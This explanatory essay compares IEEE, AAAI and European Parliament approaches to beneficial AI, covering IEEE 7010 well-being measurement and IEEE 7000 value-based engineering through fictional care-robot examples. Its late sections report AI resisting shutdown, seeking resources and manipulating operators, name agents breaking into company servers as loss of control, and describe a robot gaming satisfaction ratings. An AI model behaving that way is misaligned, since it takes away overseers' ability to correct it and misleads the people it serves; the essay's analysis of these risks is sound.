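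The Initiative holds that people should never delegate some decisions to A/IS. It asks governments and industry to identify these decisions and set rules that keep them under human control. Identifying them is the difficult part. A legislature could forbid software to sentence offenders, for instance, but it would then have to decide whether a judge who signs whatever sentence the software suggests has delegated the decision.

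### Criticism and replies

Marc Böhlen, a professor of media study who worked on well-being for the Initiative, was one of its sharpest critics. He supported its goals but thought the organisers were rushing to publish first. In openDemocracy's *Industry standards won't give artificial intelligence a conscience*, he imagined a robot that answers the "why did you do that?" button by saying it did what its programmers told it to do. A company could use such a robot to nominally meet the transparency requirement, gain a seal of approval and sell a questionable product. He feared that the result might be "an ethics whitewashing mechanism".

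Böhlen spoke before the First Edition was published. That edition kept the button, but the Initiative offers it only as an example. It recommends writing standards with measurable, testable levels of transparency, and the IEEE began work on one, IEEE 7001, in response. A good standard would let an assessor reject the robot's empty answer, so Böhlen's criticism applies more to the principles than to the standards work based on them.

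Studies of companies also found the guidance hard to use. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an industry study, reports that professionals dealt with ethical issues through widely differing ad hoc methods and that guidelines such as the IEEE's were "not actionable". Developers also doubted that users could understand the technical details that the Initiative encourages companies to give them. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019) adds that the Initiative itself acknowledged that guidelines would probably not change how developers work. Both studies appeared only months after the First Edition, so they can't show its later effects, but they suggest that engineers needed tools or legal duties more than another set of principles.

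Broad principles can also hide disagreement, as Mittelstadt warned, and *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) adds that a superficial consensus may discourage debate about how to balance those principles. A case in the Initiative's chapter on law illustrates the problem. From 2005 the police in Memphis, Tennessee, used software called Blue CRUSH to predict where and when crimes were likely, and explained it to residents at more than 200 meetings. The Initiative credits this predictive policing with helping to cut crime by over 30 per cent by 2013, though a fall over time doesn't prove the software caused it. The Initiative also warns that such programs may learn from arrests, which partly reflect where the police already patrol, and so send officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

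The Initiative accepts that predictive policing can improve well-being by reducing crime but can also erode privacy. Its principles do not determine which should take priority, and it says that cultures and legal traditions may resolve such conflicts differently. That is reasonable in a document meant for every country and every kind of machine, but it also allows a company to endorse all eight principles without making any difficult choices.

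Other critics found the first draft biased towards Western views, and the organisers responded by recruiting a larger and more diverse panel, according to Calvo and Peters, who helped to write the second draft. The First Edition discusses Buddhist, Confucian, Ubuntu and Shinto ethics as well as Western philosophy. Public comment was less balanced, as 16 of the 73 entries in the list of comments on the second draft came from groups at the University of Virginia, mostly engineering students.

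Böhlen complained instead that the Initiative welcomed many voices but pursued a single goal, getting AI to market. The membership of the General Principles committee gives this some support. At least nine of its 22 listed members ran or worked for companies, while two came from ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression. But the principles put benefits to humanity and the environment above commercial considerations, which an industry lobby would be unlikely to propose.

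Ross Nippoldt, a software tester who commented on the second draft, argued that self-regulation had failed in industries from banking to tobacco, and asked for unbiased outside checks. The First Edition partly meets this request. In an endnote, it calls for competent agencies to certify A/IS, with public authorities taking part or in control, but the Initiative has no power to make that happen.

### The Initiative's work since 2019

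By the time the First Edition appeared, the IEEE Global Initiative's work had inspired 14 standards projects and a certification programme. The Initiative notes that an expert group advising the European Commission had named *Ethically Aligned Design* as a major source of inspiration for its draft guidelines on trustworthy AI.

The volunteers then wrote for particular audiences. IEEE's first paper in a series on *Ethically Aligned Design* for business argues that ethics is the responsibility of everyone who works with AI, not just ethicists. It also gives companies a framework for judging how ready they are to put ethics into practice.

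In 2023 the Initiative's executive committee agreed on a new phase, the Global Initiative 2.0, prompted partly by generative AI and its role in spreading disinformation. IEEE describes plans for a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", which would urge developers to build safety into designs from the start rather than reduce risks afterwards. A subgroup would explore a further family of standards for generative AI and large language models. The Initiative also plans toolkits for particular industries and government departments, a network of "AI Safety Champions", and a campaign to make the IEEE 7000 series better known. The First Edition anticipated further editions, but the listed goals do not include one.

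IEEE renewed the Global Initiative 2.0 in 2026. Its related programmes now include ten courses on ethics in AI design and free access to standards on AI ethics and governance, according to IEEE's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*. Free access makes it easier for a small company or public body to check a supplier's claims against a standard.

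## What do the three bodies mean by benefit to humanity?

The European Parliament, the AAAI and the IEEE all want intelligent machines to benefit humanity, but they could judge the same machine differently. The Parliament cares whether people keep their rights and dignity and whether the gains reach everyone. The AAAI puts the public good first and gives priority to less advantaged groups when interests conflict. The IEEE looks for measurable improvements in human well-being, and in 2020 it published IEEE 7010, a method for measuring them. None of the three has finished rules for AI that surpasses people. The IEEE Global Initiative came closest with a draft chapter, which it left out of the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*.

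### Three ideas of benefit

In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament wanted AI and robotics to serve humanity and their benefits to be "broadly shared". It feared that robotics could concentrate wealth and influence in the hands of a minority. It also wanted designers to preserve each person's dignity, autonomy and self-determination, especially in care and companionship. By these standards, a robotic prosthesis that works well would still fall short if only rich patients could afford it. So would a cheap care robot that humiliated a few of its users, even if most users benefited, because the Charter on Robotics treats dignity as something to respect "always".

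Under the AAAI code, AI professionals should contribute to society and to human well-being, including human rights, autonomy and a safe natural environment. The code does not define the public good or specify how to measure it. The needs of less advantaged groups should get "increased attention" but not automatic priority, so professionals have to judge how much attention to give them.

The IEEE Global Initiative's goal is Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, which translates roughly as flourishing. Human rights are also one of its eight principles, so it does not simply trade rights for happiness. It differs from the other two bodies in demanding evidence of benefit. It argues that nobody can prove that a machine benefits humanity without clear indicators of the benefit. It considers profit, gross domestic product and consumption poor indicators because they leave out mental health, relationships,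 fairness and the environment.

### A robot that seems to care

Suppose a care home gives a companion robot to a lonely 84-year-old widower. The robot remembers his wife's name and tells him in the morning that it missed him. He knows it is a machine, but he believes it is fond of him, and he is happier than he has been for years.

The Parliament would probably object to the pretence and to any loss of human company, but not to the robot itself, because it listed companionship among the legitimate uses of care robots. Its licence for designers includes a rule against deceiving or exploiting vulnerable users. The separate duty to make robots identifiable as robots would not help here, because the widower knows it is a robot and is wrong only about its feelings. The Parliament also wanted special attention paid to emotional attachment among children, elderly people and people with disabilities,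 and it warned that replacing human carers could "dehumanise caring practices".

The AAAI's position is harder to predict. The widower's comfort is part of the public good, and he arguably belongs to a less advantaged group. But the code forbids deliberately misleading claims and requires professionals to disclose a system's limitations to "the appropriate parties". That could mean the widower himself, in which case someone has to tell him that the robot feels nothing, or it could mean the care home, in which case the manufacturer can tell the managers and he may never find out.

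For the IEEE, much depends on what the assessor measures. If the assessor surveyed his mood, the robot would count as a success. A broader assessment might show that he now sees less of his daughter. But if every indicator improved, any objection would have to rest on another principle, such as human rights.

The resident's happiness is real and should count, even if the robot feels no affection for him. To find out whether he needs the false belief, the manufacturer could give new residents a version that is just as attentive but never claims to have feelings. If they benefit about as much, there is no reason to keep the pretence. If the benefit disappears, the three bodies really disagree, and someone has to decide whether comfort can justify deception.

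### How IEEE 7010 works

IEEE 7010 is free to read, and IEEE (2020) lists it as an active standard. Formally, it is a "recommended practice". Schiff, Ayesh and two colleagues (2020), who all helped to write the standard, explain in their paper *IEEE 7010* that a recommended practice is stronger than a guide, which describes what users can do, but weaker than a full standard, which sets out what they must do.

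The standard defines well-being as "continuous and sustainable physical, mental, and social flourishing", for communities as well as individuals, with their economic needs met in a thriving natural environment. It divides this into twelve domains:

- **People's inner lives:** affect (positive and negative feelings), satisfaction with life, and psychological well-being
- **Their circumstances:** health, education, work, economy and human settlements
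- **The world around them:** community, culture, government and the environment

The three headings are only for convenience. Each domain comes with sample indicators from established research on well-being. Some are subjective, such as a person's rating of their own life, and others are objective, such as income. Human rights indicators belong to the government domain.

The assessment consists of five activities, shown here for the companion robot.

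1. **Analyse the system and ask people about it.** The manufacturer writes down what the robot is, what need it meets, who will use it (including people it was not meant for), who else it could affect, and how likely the good and bad effects are. It then interviews residents, relatives and staff. A daughter might mention that her father no longer rings her.
2. **Choose the indicators.** For each one, the manufacturer records the source, the domain, the reason for choosing it and any changes to it. Changes are sometimes necessary because researchers designed many indicators for whole countries, not for a few dozen residents.
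3. **Collect data.** The manufacturer takes measurements before residents receive the robot and repeats them afterwards. It also measures similar people who do not have one.
4. **Analyse the data and improve the robot.**
5. **Repeat the process**, correcting the choice of indicators as well as the robot.

Suppose that 60 residents receive the robot and 60 similar residents do not, and that the manufacturer measures both groups at the start and after six months. A common way to estimate the robot's effect is to subtract the change in the comparison group from the change in the robot group:

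effect = (robot group after − robot group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

All the figures below are invented.

| Domain and indicator | With the robot | Without it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life, rated from 0 to 10 | 5.2 → 6.4 | 5.3 → 5.7 | +0.8 |
| Affect: days per week on which the resident felt lonely | 4.1 → 2.3 | 4.0 → 3.6 | −1.4 |
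| Community: hours per week spent with other people | 9.0 → 6.5 | 9.2 → 8.9 | −2.2 |

Without a comparison group, the manufacturer would have credited the robot with a 1.2-point gain in satisfaction. Residents who had no robot gained a third as much, perhaps because summer had come. If the changes in individual residents had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the robot's effect on satisfaction would run from about 0.1 to 1.5 points, so the true effect could be tiny and the rest due to chance.

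The residents with robots feel less lonely and more satisfied, but they spend over two hours less each week with other people. IEEE 7010 has no method for weighing one effect against the other, and largely leaves the response to the organisation. The manufacturer might have the robot suggest a phone call to a relative, then measure again. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) argue that the lack of guidance at this stage is the hardest problem for such assessments. A developer can use an established indicator to find out that a system has increased air pollution, but no table lists a technical remedy for each kind of harm.

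### Who chooses the indicators?

A manufacturer that measured only loneliness would have reported an unqualified success. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2023) points out that there is no agreed process for deciding which dimensions of well-being matter most for a given system. Some psychologists concentrate on pleasant feelings and satisfaction with life, while others emphasise meaning, personal growth and good relationships. Traditions such as the African philosophy of Ubuntu offer further definitions. Facebook and YouTube both adopted metrics for something like well-being, but critics complained that neither had consulted the people affected.

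Under IEEE 7010, the developer must consult those people and give reasons for every indicator. The reasons make a biased selection easier to spot, but only if an outsider sees them, and reporting them publicly is optional. A care home buying the robot would do well to ask for the full list of indicators, including those the manufacturer considered and rejected.

An average can also hide losses among some residents. The gain of 0.8 points could consist of 50 residents who gained 1.2 points each and ten residents with dementia who lost 1.2 each. Under the AAAI's priority for the less advantaged, those ten losses would be the most important finding in the study, and the Parliament's concern for a fair share supports the same conclusion. *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (2020) proposes a method that builds on IEEE 7010 and also examines how costs and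 benefits fall on different groups. This is a clear improvement and takes little extra work, since the manufacturer already has the data for each resident.

### What can anyone attribute to the system?

People's lives change for many reasons. Van der Maden and colleagues give the example of a teenager who starts eating differently, perhaps because of pictures on Instagram or a breakup. Two problems can also cause each other, as poor sleep and poor mental health do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the concern that most measures of well-being rely on correlates, which makes causes hard to establish.

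Schiff and colleagues accept that attribution is difficult, but see this as a reason to improve the assessments rather than abandon them. They are right about products like the companion robot, because the manufacturer can choose at random which residents receive one first. Their reply is weaker for a social network or a chatbot that most people already use, because few comparable non-users remain, and even they have friends and colleagues who use it.

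Timing is also a problem because companies change AI systems faster than well-being changes. If the manufacturer updates the robot every month, the six-month results combine the effects of several versions, and the current version may behave differently from all of them.

The most serious danger comes when a company trains the system to improve the indicators. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A robot trained to raise satisfaction ratings might learn to ask for them just after playing a resident's favourite song. The paper recommends combining metrics with qualitative accounts, which here would mean talking to residents and their families. Keeping some indicators out of training and using them only to check the result would also help.

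The research that van der Maden and colleagues review does not show that behaviour can replace people's own reports of their well-being. Developers may still prefer to infer well-being from behaviour, such as the hours a resident spends with the robot, because few people want to answer a questionnaire every day. But a resident may spend all day with the robot because he enjoys it or because nobody else visits. More intrusive data, such as recordings of facial expressions, would add a privacy problem that IEEE 7010 leaves mainly to data protection law.

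When the standard appeared in 2020, the only case studies of its use were hypothetical. A later working group, IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, aims to produce guides, workshops and possibly further standards based on it. Until organisations publish real assessments, the case for IEEE 7010 rests on its design rather than on any record of making people better off.

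### AI that surpasses people

IEEE 7010 relies on people measuring a system's effects and then correcting the system. That may not work with AI far more capable than its operators, because it could resist correction or do great harm before anyone measured its effects.

The AAAI took up the subject first, in 2008, when its president, Eric Horvitz, commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI. According to the AAAI announcement, the study's scope included machines that reach or surpass human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. According to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, they worked in three groups, on near-term concerns, more speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical problems.

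In the chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve itself at an accelerating rate. The panel also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

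The Parliament was more open to the possibility in 2017 but did less about it. A recital in its resolution, which gives background and imposes no obligations, states that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Apart from its general demand for human control, the closest the Parliament came to acting on this was to call for research into long-term risks and opportunities and for a public dialogue. It requested a law to address developments foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years.

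The IEEE Global Initiative gave developers far more specific advice in its 2016 draft, in a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities, and superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The chapter warned that a very capable system with a badly specified goal might seek resources or protect itself from being switched off, because both would help it reach almost any goal. Its recommendations included the following:

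- Developers should make systems "corrigible", so that they let operators shut them down or modify them, and do not resist.
- Systems should be safe by design. If a system has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and only its restraints prevent it, it does not qualify. Restraints and monitoring should serve as a backup.
- Developers should consider safety from the start. The chapter compared AI to the programming language C, whose designers chose an efficient way of marking the end of a piece of text and thereby exposed programs to attacks that were still common decades later.
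- Organisations should set up review boards and decide in advance which events trigger a special review, such as a system improving itself rapidly or performing far better than expected.
- Researchers should share safety work openly, but weigh the risks before publishing other results.

The chapter also adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for everyone's benefit and in line with widely supported moral ideals. This resembles the Parliament's wish for shared gains, although the principle leaves open who decides which ideals qualify. More unusually, the chapter recommended seeking designs that would turn out well whatever the moral character of the people running them. This is sensible, since the principle offers little protection against a developer who ignores it.

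The chapter remained in the 2017 draft, but the committee did not finish it in time for the First Edition of 2019. The Initiative left open whether it would appear there later or in another IEEE publication. A company that follows the First Edition therefore has the general principles but not the chapter's advice on corrigibility or special reviews.

### The 2025 panel and the progress since

The AAAI returned to the subject with a panel of 24 experienced researchers, led by its president, Francesca Rossi. The panel's report, published in March 2025, includes AGI among its 17 topics (AAAI, 2025). Some of the researchers continued the discussion in a video panel that December, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

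The panel also surveyed 475 people. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67 per cent came from academia and 53 per cent from North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that only 19 per cent worked for companies, so the survey reflects academic opinion more than the views of people building the largest models.

When asked how likely scaling up current approaches was to achieve AGI, 76 per cent of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes scaling as adding more computing power and data. Respondents also preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly, by 77 per cent to 23 per cent.

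The question answered by the 76 per cent was about scaling, which is only one route to AGI, so the figure is not a forecast that AGI is far away. A respondent could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect new methods to succeed soon. Rapid progress since the survey shows that the majority's answer was a poor guide to how fast AI would advance, but it does not prove them wrong about scaling, because developers have improved their methods as well as adding computing power.

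That advance has been large. As of December 2026, AI surpasses most people at many demanding intellectual tasks, whether or not it is called AGI.

The 2009 panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control over AI. The first doubt has held up better than the second, though neither question is settled. Developers now use AI to help build its successors, but this has not so far set off runaway self-improvement. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were a small-scale example of loss of control.

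The panel's advice to reassure the public has held up least well. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety calling the reduction of the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority.

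## How does the IEEE 7000 standard turn a value into a design requirement?

An organisation following IEEE 7000 asks the people affected by a planned system what they value, ranks the answers, and turns each value into a requirement it can build and test. For a care robot, "dignity" can become a requirement that a shutter cover the camera before the owner undresses. The standard describes this process, but the organisation chooses the values and decides what level of performance is good enough. It can therefore follow every step and still build something harmful, although it will leave a written record of its choices.

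Volunteers began work on the standard in 2016. They answered more than a thousand comments in three ballots, according to Technology and Society, before the IEEE approved the seventh draft in June 2021. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) then adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, *Systems and software engineering* (2022). The standard applies to all kinds of products, including AI, and to organisations of any size.

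### Five processes and a new job

The standard grew out of value-based engineering, a method that Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business sketched in 2016. She was vice-chair of the working group and wrote the standard's first draft. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how a project runs in practice. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020), written before the standard was final, gives more detail on who should decide and sign what.

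| Process | Who does most of the work | What they write down |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations and context exploration | Product managers and engineers | A description of the system, its data, its surroundings and everyone it affects |
| Ethical values elicitation and prioritisation | Stakeholders and a "Value Lead", then executives | Groups of related values, in ranked order |
| Ethical requirements definition | The Value Lead, managers and engineers | Ethical value requirements, in a document called the Value Register |
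| Ethical risk-based design | Engineers | Threats to each requirement, and system requirements that counter them |
| Transparency management | The whole project team | An up-to-date Value Register |

The Value Lead is a new kind of specialist who knows enough about ethics, law and technology to guide the other participants through the process. Managers and engineers remain responsible for their own decisions, so the standard specifies that the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics".

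### Describing the robot and its surroundings

Suppose a company is developing a robot for old people who live alone. The robot uses a camera to monitor for falls and calls a relative or a call centre if it detects one. One of its testers will be an 86-year-old woman. A carer helps her wash every morning, and her daughter lives two hours away. The company, the robot and all the figures in this example are fictional.

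The team begins by describing what the robot does, what data it collects and who receives that data. It lists the people who will deal with the robot directly, such as the woman, her carer, her daughter and the call centre's staff. It also lists people the robot affects indirectly, such as a neighbour who drops in for coffee and care workers whose hours the local council might cut.

Spiekermann and Winkler want the team to visit the places where people will use the system, if possible. The team might learn there that the carer sometimes washes the woman at a basin in her bedroom, which a floor plan would not show.

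The description also has to cover the company's suppliers. If the robot sends its pictures to a cloud service, the woman's privacy depends on that service too. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend that the company include at least all direct suppliers in the analysis and check that it can get access to the relevant parts of their systems. Getting this access is hard for a small company with little bargaining power. If the cloud service won't reveal who can open the pictures, the company can look for another supplier or have the robot analyse the pictures itself.

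### Three questions about values

The Value Lead then asks the stakeholders three questions, each based on an ethical theory:

- **Utilitarianism:** What good and bad effects would the robot have if many people used it? The daughter says she would sleep better. The neighbour doesn't want a machine to film her.
- **Virtue ethics:** What would years of use do to people's character? The carer worries that families will become less attentive, and that her client will lose the confidence to walk around alone.
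- **Duty ethics:** Which principles that the robot affects are so important that society should preserve them? The woman answers that nobody should see her undressed unless she has agreed to it.

All three theories come from Western philosophy. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that most cultures have some idea of a virtuous person and of duty. The standard also encourages a fourth question based on the local philosophical or spiritual tradition.

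The Value Lead sorts the answers into core values, which people want for their own sake, and more specific qualities that support or undermine them. Here, dignity is a core value, and "nobody sees her undressed" is a quality that supports it. An engineer can't build dignity itself into a robot but can add a shutter that makes this quality possible.

Counting how often people mention a value is one way to find the core values, but it could miss dignity if only the woman brought it up. The Value Lead should therefore use judgement as well, and check the result with the stakeholders. The Value Lead also adds qualities that the stakeholders overlooked. For example, people who worry about privacy may mention strangers seeing the pictures, but not their own right under EU data protection law to obtain a copy.

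Value Leads should not begin with a ready-made list of values, because a list may narrow what people look for. Spiekermann and Winkler describe two groups of students who analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. The group that had read a list of principles named privacy as the main ethical challenge. The other group visited the shop and talked to customers, who cared most about getting help quickly and would share their location in return. This is limited evidence against lists, because only the second group talked to customers. Such conversations might have changed the first group's answer even after it had read the list.

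### Ranking the values

The executives and stakeholders now rank the core values together, using seven criteria from IEEE 7000. Stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm. The organisation should not use people merely as a means to an end. It should respect its own stated principles and be able to commit to the ranking in its business mission. It should also preserve the environment as far as possible and consider existing ethical guidelines. Its leaders should be able to accept responsibility for the ranking according to their personal principles.

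Suppose the sales director wants to put the family's peace of mind first, because relatives usually pay for the robot. This conflicts with the criterion about using people merely as a means, since the robot could then film a woman in the bath to reassure her daughter. After some argument, the executives and stakeholders agree on this order:

1. Dignity
2. Safety
3. Privacy
4. Independence
5. The family's peace of mind

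Privacy ranks third, but the company still has to obey data protection law in full. The fashion shop, too, might have to move privacy back above helpfulness, or at least high enough for its system to comply with the law.

Spiekermann and Winkler also draw on Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century philosopher who thought that values have a natural order, in which higher values last longer, satisfy people more deeply and are worth having for their own sake. Respect therefore ranks above efficiency, since one can always ask what efficiency is good for. These criteria are much less helpful for choosing between a person's dignity and her life.

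### From dignity to a shutter

The team now translates each quality into one or more ethical value requirements, which are statements of what the system or the organisation must do to respect a chosen value. Each requirement gets a number that links it to its value, and should have a threshold that someone can test. Part of the Value Register might look like this:

| No. | Value and quality | Ethical value requirement | Test |
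|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Dignity: nobody sees her undressed | The camera is off whenever she washes or dresses | No pictures in 300 staged washes, in the bathroom and the bedroom |
| 1.2 | Dignity: she decides when the robot watches | She can switch the camera off without help and can tell that it is off | 19 of 20 people over 80 manage both at the first attempt |
| 2.1 | Safety: help comes quickly | Someone speaks to her within two minutes of a fall in any room | At least 57 of 60 staged falls in each room |
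| 3.1 | Privacy: she controls the pictures | No picture leaves her home unless the robot has detected a fall | An engineer records all data leaving the robot for a week |

Some requirements concern the organisation more than the machine. To meet requirement 2.1, the company needs good sensors, but it also needs enough call centre staff to answer at three in the morning.

Engineers then ask what could prevent the robot from meeting each requirement. IEEE 7000 calls each possible cause of failure a threat and each countermeasure a control. For requirement 1.1, the analysis might produce the following:

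| Threat | Control |
|---|---|
| The carer washes her in the bedroom, where the robot doesn't expect it | A large button and a spoken command both close a shutter over the camera |
| Both women forget to use them | The shutter also closes when the robot enters the bathroom or detects running water |
| A software fault turns the camera back on | The shutter is mechanical, and closing it cuts the camera's power |
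| The daughter tries to look in from her phone | Nobody can open the shutter from outside the home |

The controls become system requirements that an engineer can implement without having discussed dignity, such as "the shutter shall close within one second of any of these signals and stay closed until the resident or her carer opens it".

Ordinary requirements need only a light version of this analysis. The team should go further if a failure could seriously harm someone or breach an important law, as it clearly could with pictures of a naked woman. In such cases, the team judges how much damage a failure would do and how likely each threat is, chooses stronger controls where necessary, and records the remaining risk.

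Even if the shutter worked in all 300 staged washes, some risk would remain to be recorded. At 95 per cent confidence, it could still fail in as many as 1 in 100 washes, or three or four times a year for someone who washes daily. Requirement 3.1 limits the damage because the pictures from such a failure would normally stay inside the robot.

### When the camera is off and she falls

Requirements 1.1 and 2.1 conflict, because the woman could slip on the wet bathroom floor while the camera is off. Dignity ranks above safety, so the engineers can't solve the problem by leaving the camera on. But the safety requirement still applies, and they have to treat the closed shutter as a threat to safety and find another control.

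They could install a radar sensor in the bathroom, which detects movement without taking a picture. Suppose it detects 51 of 60 staged falls, six short of the threshold. The engineers add another sensor near the floor and repeat the test, and the two together detect 58. The robot now meets both requirements, but the equipment is more expensive.

If no combination of sensors had passed, the company would have had to return to the stakeholders. It could have asked them to accept a lower safety threshold, sold the robot only to people who have a carer with them when they wash, or given up the product. After a bad fall, the resident might prefer to keep the camera on in the bathroom, and the company would then have to revise requirement 1.1 to allow for her choice.

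The process works best when engineers can find a design that serves both values. When they can't, the ranking determines who bears the risk. Here that would be the woman on the bathroom floor, so her consent matters more than any executive's approval.

Airport security has faced a similar conflict. After the September 11th attacks, airports introduced full-body scanners that could expose intimate details of passengers' bodies, as Spiekermann (2023) describes in *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering*. Many scanners now mark suspicious objects on a generic outline of a person instead, which protects privacy without giving up the search.

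### Keeping the record open

The numbering lets an assessor trace the shutter back to the woman's remark about being seen undressed, or start from dignity and check that every quality led to a requirement. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend that the register also name the stakeholders and record their disagreements. Executives should sign the ranking, and engineers should sign for the strength of the controls they choose. If nobody wants to sign for a decision, there is good reason to reconsider it. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, it took months to establish who had decided to build the deceptive software.

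The company should keep updating the register after it starts selling the robot. It might find that many residents leave the shutter closed all day because they don't trust it to close in time. The robot would then protect their dignity but fail to detect falls in the living room. The team would enter this as a new threat to safety and look for a control, perhaps a shutter that clicks loudly enough for an old person to hear.

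### Do the ethical theories help?

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared the three ethical questions with a product roadmap, a common business tool for planning which features to add over time. They asked 71 master's students of information systems to plan one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine service. The students first drew up a roadmap based on technological trends, competitors and users' presumed needs. Several weeks later, after six hours of teaching on the theories, they analysed the same product with the three questions. The researchers didn't count ideas that a student repeated.

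The students working on telemedicine formed 18 teams, so the averages are per student or team.

| Average number of | In the roadmap | Added by the ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.3 | 4.9 |

Utilitarianism produced the most ideas about values, averaging 9.3, compared with 5.9 for virtue ethics and 2.5 for duty ethics. But virtue ethics produced 44 of the 47 virtues identified in the study. For example, it led students to ask whether patients who can always reach a doctor online will become impatient. These results support using several theories together.

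The comparison on harms is weaker than it looks because the utilitarian task explicitly required participants to identify harms, while the roadmap task covered technology, competition and users' needs. The study therefore shows that people find harms when told to look for them, which is useful to know because companies often don't ask. To find out what the theories add, the researchers would need another group that only had to answer "who could this product hurt, and how?"

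All participants also did the tasks in the same order, so practice may have helped them with the second. The participants were students, as Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge, and experienced product managers might have spotted more problems at the start. The researchers counted ideas but did not test whether the harms were likely or whether anyone built a better product as a result.

One of the study's findings points to a gap in the method. Only 1.1 per cent of the value ideas from the ethical questions concerned the environment, and the roadmaps contained no environmental ideas. IEEE 7000 includes the environment among its criteria for ranking values, but a company may overlook the environment if no stakeholder has raised it.

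Promoters of the standard have made bolder claims. A launch announcement on Business Wire reported that test users found ten issues per person and called this a "massive improvement" on roadmaps. Spiekermann and Winkler wrote that value-based engineering detects ten times more harms than ordinary methods. The 2023 study doesn't support that figure, because its roadmaps contained no harms and so provide no baseline for a ratio.

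### A start-up that didn't want to hear the warning

The Vienna researchers also tried the method on a real telemedicine start-up. Patients would talk by video to a general practitioner, who would refer them to specialists rated highly by other doctors. The company's business plan mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. Using the three questions, stakeholder representatives identified 253 possible positive effects on values and 214 negative ones. The researchers then spent several days grouping these into 14 core values.

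The stakeholders warned that ratings could make doctors envious, competitive and dishonest, and that patients might lie on video to get a sick note. Spiekermann and Winkler advised the company to become a platform where doctors help each other with difficult diagnoses. The chief executive instead kept the ratings and chose to promote equal access to specialists, regardless of a patient's income or insurance.

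The warning that rivalry among doctors could undermine his idea came a year into the project, and he didn't want to hear it. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, then abandoned the ratings when they refused to cooperate. The method had identified a serious problem that he might have avoided by listening. But this is one case, reported by the people who designed the method and gave the advice.

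Spiekermann also interviewed the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, after a project there. He estimated that the method changes 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system, and said he would "definitely use it again". His estimate suggests that a company may have to change a lot to use the method. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend starting before the business idea is fixed, since an existing product may need a different architecture and different suppliers, and investors may not want to pay for these changes.

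### Can a company follow every step and still do harm?

Suppose a competitor also builds a care robot and follows all five processes. It consults residents and relatives but hears mostly from worried sons and daughters, and it ranks safety first. It requires the camera shutter to close in at least 90 per cent of washes. The robot achieves 92 per cent and passes. A woman who washes every day will still be undressed in front of a working camera about 29 times a year.

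IEEE 7000 sets no numerical limit that would rule this out. According to its scope statement, the international (ISO/IEC/IEEE) edition gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. Following the standard does not amount to complying with the law or guarantee safety, according to a notice in the text.

Defenders can answer that the competitor followed the steps badly. Spiekermann and Winkler want stakeholders to give genuine consent to the ranking, and forbid executives to impose it by "brute force". The ranking criteria should also have stopped the company, because its robot uses an old woman's exposure as a means to reassure her children. This is a fair reply if the company is careless or cynical. But the company itself judges whether it meets the criteria, and one that sincerely believes a few exposures are acceptable if they prevent deaths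 could conclude that it meets them.

Spiekermann and Winkler also say that a company's priorities must stay within the law and human rights, and that it must consider abandoning a product on ethical grounds. The legal limit is a real threshold, but it comes from outside the standard, and companies need ethics most where the law is vague or has no rule. The duty to consider abandoning a product is weaker. The telemedicine company's chief executive received a clear warning but carried on until the doctors' associations refused to cooperate.

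Another defence is that no fixed list of values could suit every product. Social Europe's *Value-based engineering v the Silicon Valley zeitgeist* argues that value lists imposed from above "won't do the job" and that companies need people trained as Value Leads. A universal list might include privacy but omit the confidence to walk around one's own home. This is a good reason to let companies search for values themselves, but it does not justify having no minimum, because a company could respect a few fixed limits and still look for further values.

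Spiekermann and Winkler argue that nobody can fully measure whether a product is ethical, since people notice and appreciate different values. They propose judging the engineers' effort instead, with the register as "objective proof of that intent". This confuses the engineers' intentions with the product's effects, which an assessor should judge separately. Good intentions may matter when deciding whether to blame the engineers, but they don't change how the product affects people.

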